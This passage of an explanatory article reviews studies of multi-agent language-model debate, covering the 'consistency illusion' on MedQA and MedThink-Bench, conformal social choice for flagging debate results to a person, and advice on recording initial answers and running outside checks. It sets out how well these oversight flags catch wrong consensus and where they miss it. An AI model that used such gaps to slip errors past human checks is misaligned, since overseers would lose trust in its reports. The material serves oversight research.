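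Wang and Yang also tested a stricter prompt. Each agent had to state a claim and a medical fact that supported it. When revising, the agent also had to indicate whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was extending a particular claim by another agent. The table compares this prompt with ordinary debate.

| Dataset and prompt | Contradictions before (%) | Contradictions after (%) | Similarity before | Similarity after |
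|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, ordinary | 10.4 | 3.5 | 0.801 | 0.787 |
| MedQA, stated grounds | 11.7 | 9.8 | 0.835 | 0.912 |
| MedThink-Bench, ordinary | 14.4 | 5.4 | 0.801 | 0.769 |
| MedThink-Bench, stated grounds | 13.7 | 12.7 | 0.836 | 0.914 |

Wang and Yang find fewer contradictions but less similar reasoning after ordinary debate, which they call the consistency illusion. The drop in similarity is small, especially on MedQA, and the drop in contradictions is uncertain because the measurements leave out questions on which the agents gave three different answers. On MedQA, the share of such questions rose from 0.4% before the debate to 15.2% afterwards, and counting them as fully contradictory turns the drop into a rise. Such a large increase in disagreement is also odd, and responses without a readable answer may explain some of it.

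Stating grounds made the agents' reasoning more similar, but part of this may be repetition, since an agent responding to a peer's claim will often restate it. A comparison with points that medical experts had listed for the MedThink-Bench questions provides better evidence. Agents covered 8.6 percentage points less of the experts' lists in ordinary debate than when answering independently, and stating grounds recovered 5.4 of those percentage points.

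The stricter prompt did not make the answers more accurate. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points with Qwen on both datasets and by 6.0 points with Llama 3.3 70B on one, though none of these changes is statistically significant. The prompt did make conflicts easier to see. For each prompt, Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct MedQA answers with the least similar explanations. Agents cited conflicting facts in 12 of the 50 when they had to state grounds, and in 2 of the 50 after ordinary debate. An overseer can check a named fact more easily than a vague explanation.

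### From an agreed answer to a list of candidates

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, describe a method called conformal social choice, which decides when to accept the result of a debate and when to ask a person. It works as follows:

1. Three different models debate for four rounds, counting their initial answers as the first. In each round, every agent gives a probability for each possible answer.
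2. The software averages the agents' probabilities.
3. It does this first for a set of calibration questions with known answers. It then sets a cutoff that the correct answer's average probability reaches on about 95% of those questions.
4. For a new question, it keeps every answer that reaches the cutoff. If only one remains, the system accepts it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none do, the person reviews the whole question.

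To set the cutoff, the software gives each calibration question a score of 1 minus the average probability of its correct answer. With *n* calibration questions and an allowed miss rate *α*, it takes the score in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, counting from the smallest and rounding the position up. The cutoff is 1 minus that score. With 99 questions and *α* = 0.05, it is the 95th smallest score. The guarantee is then

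Pr(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − *α*.

The guarantee holds even if the agents' probabilities are inaccurate, but it requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. If the calibration questions come from last year's exam and the new question comes from a harder exam this year, the guarantee no longer applies.

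The guarantee also holds only on average over all questions, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the answers the system accepts are correct. It applies to a round chosen in advance, not to a system that stops as soon as one candidate remains.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and on two other benchmarks. The target was 95%, and the sets contained the correct answer 93.0% to 97.6% of the time, depending on the dataset and round. The table shows the last round for four of the subjects. "Flagged" means the agents agreed but more than one candidate remained.

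| Subject | Cutoff (%) | Sets with the correct answer (%) | Average candidates | Wrong consensus flagged (%) | Correct consensus flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 94.5 | 1.01 | 11.4 | 0.6 |
| Physics | 2.7 | 94.2 | 1.27 | 70.7 | 8.4 |
| Engineering | 0.5 | 95.0 | 3.84 | 88.0 | 41.1 |
| Law | 0.3 | 96.4 | 6.91 | 97.5 | 95.9 |

Across all eight subjects, the agents agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 questions. The method flagged 81.9% of these wrong answers, along with 31.9% of the correct answers the agents agreed on. A person would therefore have to check about 1,600 unanimous answers, 30% of which were wrong. About 4% of the unflagged unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

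In law, the method flagged nearly every unanimous answer, so its flags did little to identify the wrong ones. In mathematics, it flagged only 4 of 35 wrong consensuses. The guarantee allows the sets to miss the correct answer 5% of the time, and the agents agreed on a wrong answer to 5.2% of the mathematics questions, so almost every wrong consensus can go unflagged without violating the guarantee.

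Simpler rules worked about as well as the conformal method. Flagging every question where the top answer's average probability was below 95% flagged 79.4% of the wrong consensuses and only 26.8% of the correct ones. The conformal method adds a guarantee and gives the person a list of candidate answers to choose from.

### Checking before the agents talk

Initial disagreement among the agents was also informative. It preceded 469 of the 586 wrong consensuses, including 31 of the 35 in mathematics, where the conformal sets flagged only 4 after the debate. Checking every question with initial disagreement would take much more work, since there were 256 in mathematics and 1,963 overall. An overseer would also need to see the initial answers to know which questions these were.

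Debate also made the agents more confident in some wrong answers. In seven of the eight subjects, the cutoff had to be lower after the last round than after the first to keep the correct answer in about 95% of the sets. In engineering, it fell from 2.5% to 0.5%. On the questions where the agents did worst, they became even surer that the correct answer was wrong. Debate did shrink the sets in most subjects, from an average of 2.09 answers to 1.27 in physics, so it can still be useful after the initial answers have been saved.

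The evidence supports recording each agent's initial answer and explanation, then running any available outside checks before the agents see each other's work. For example, an overseer could substitute an answer back into its equation or run a program's tests. In Shu's experiment, running tests could no longer change the majority verdict after a single round of debate.

Outside checks should include some questions on which the agents agreed from the start. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 117 of the wrong consensuses began with the agents already in agreement, so comparing their initial answers would not have revealed the errors. The agents can then debate the questions the checks leave unresolved. If several people judge the result, they should each record a verdict before discussing it.
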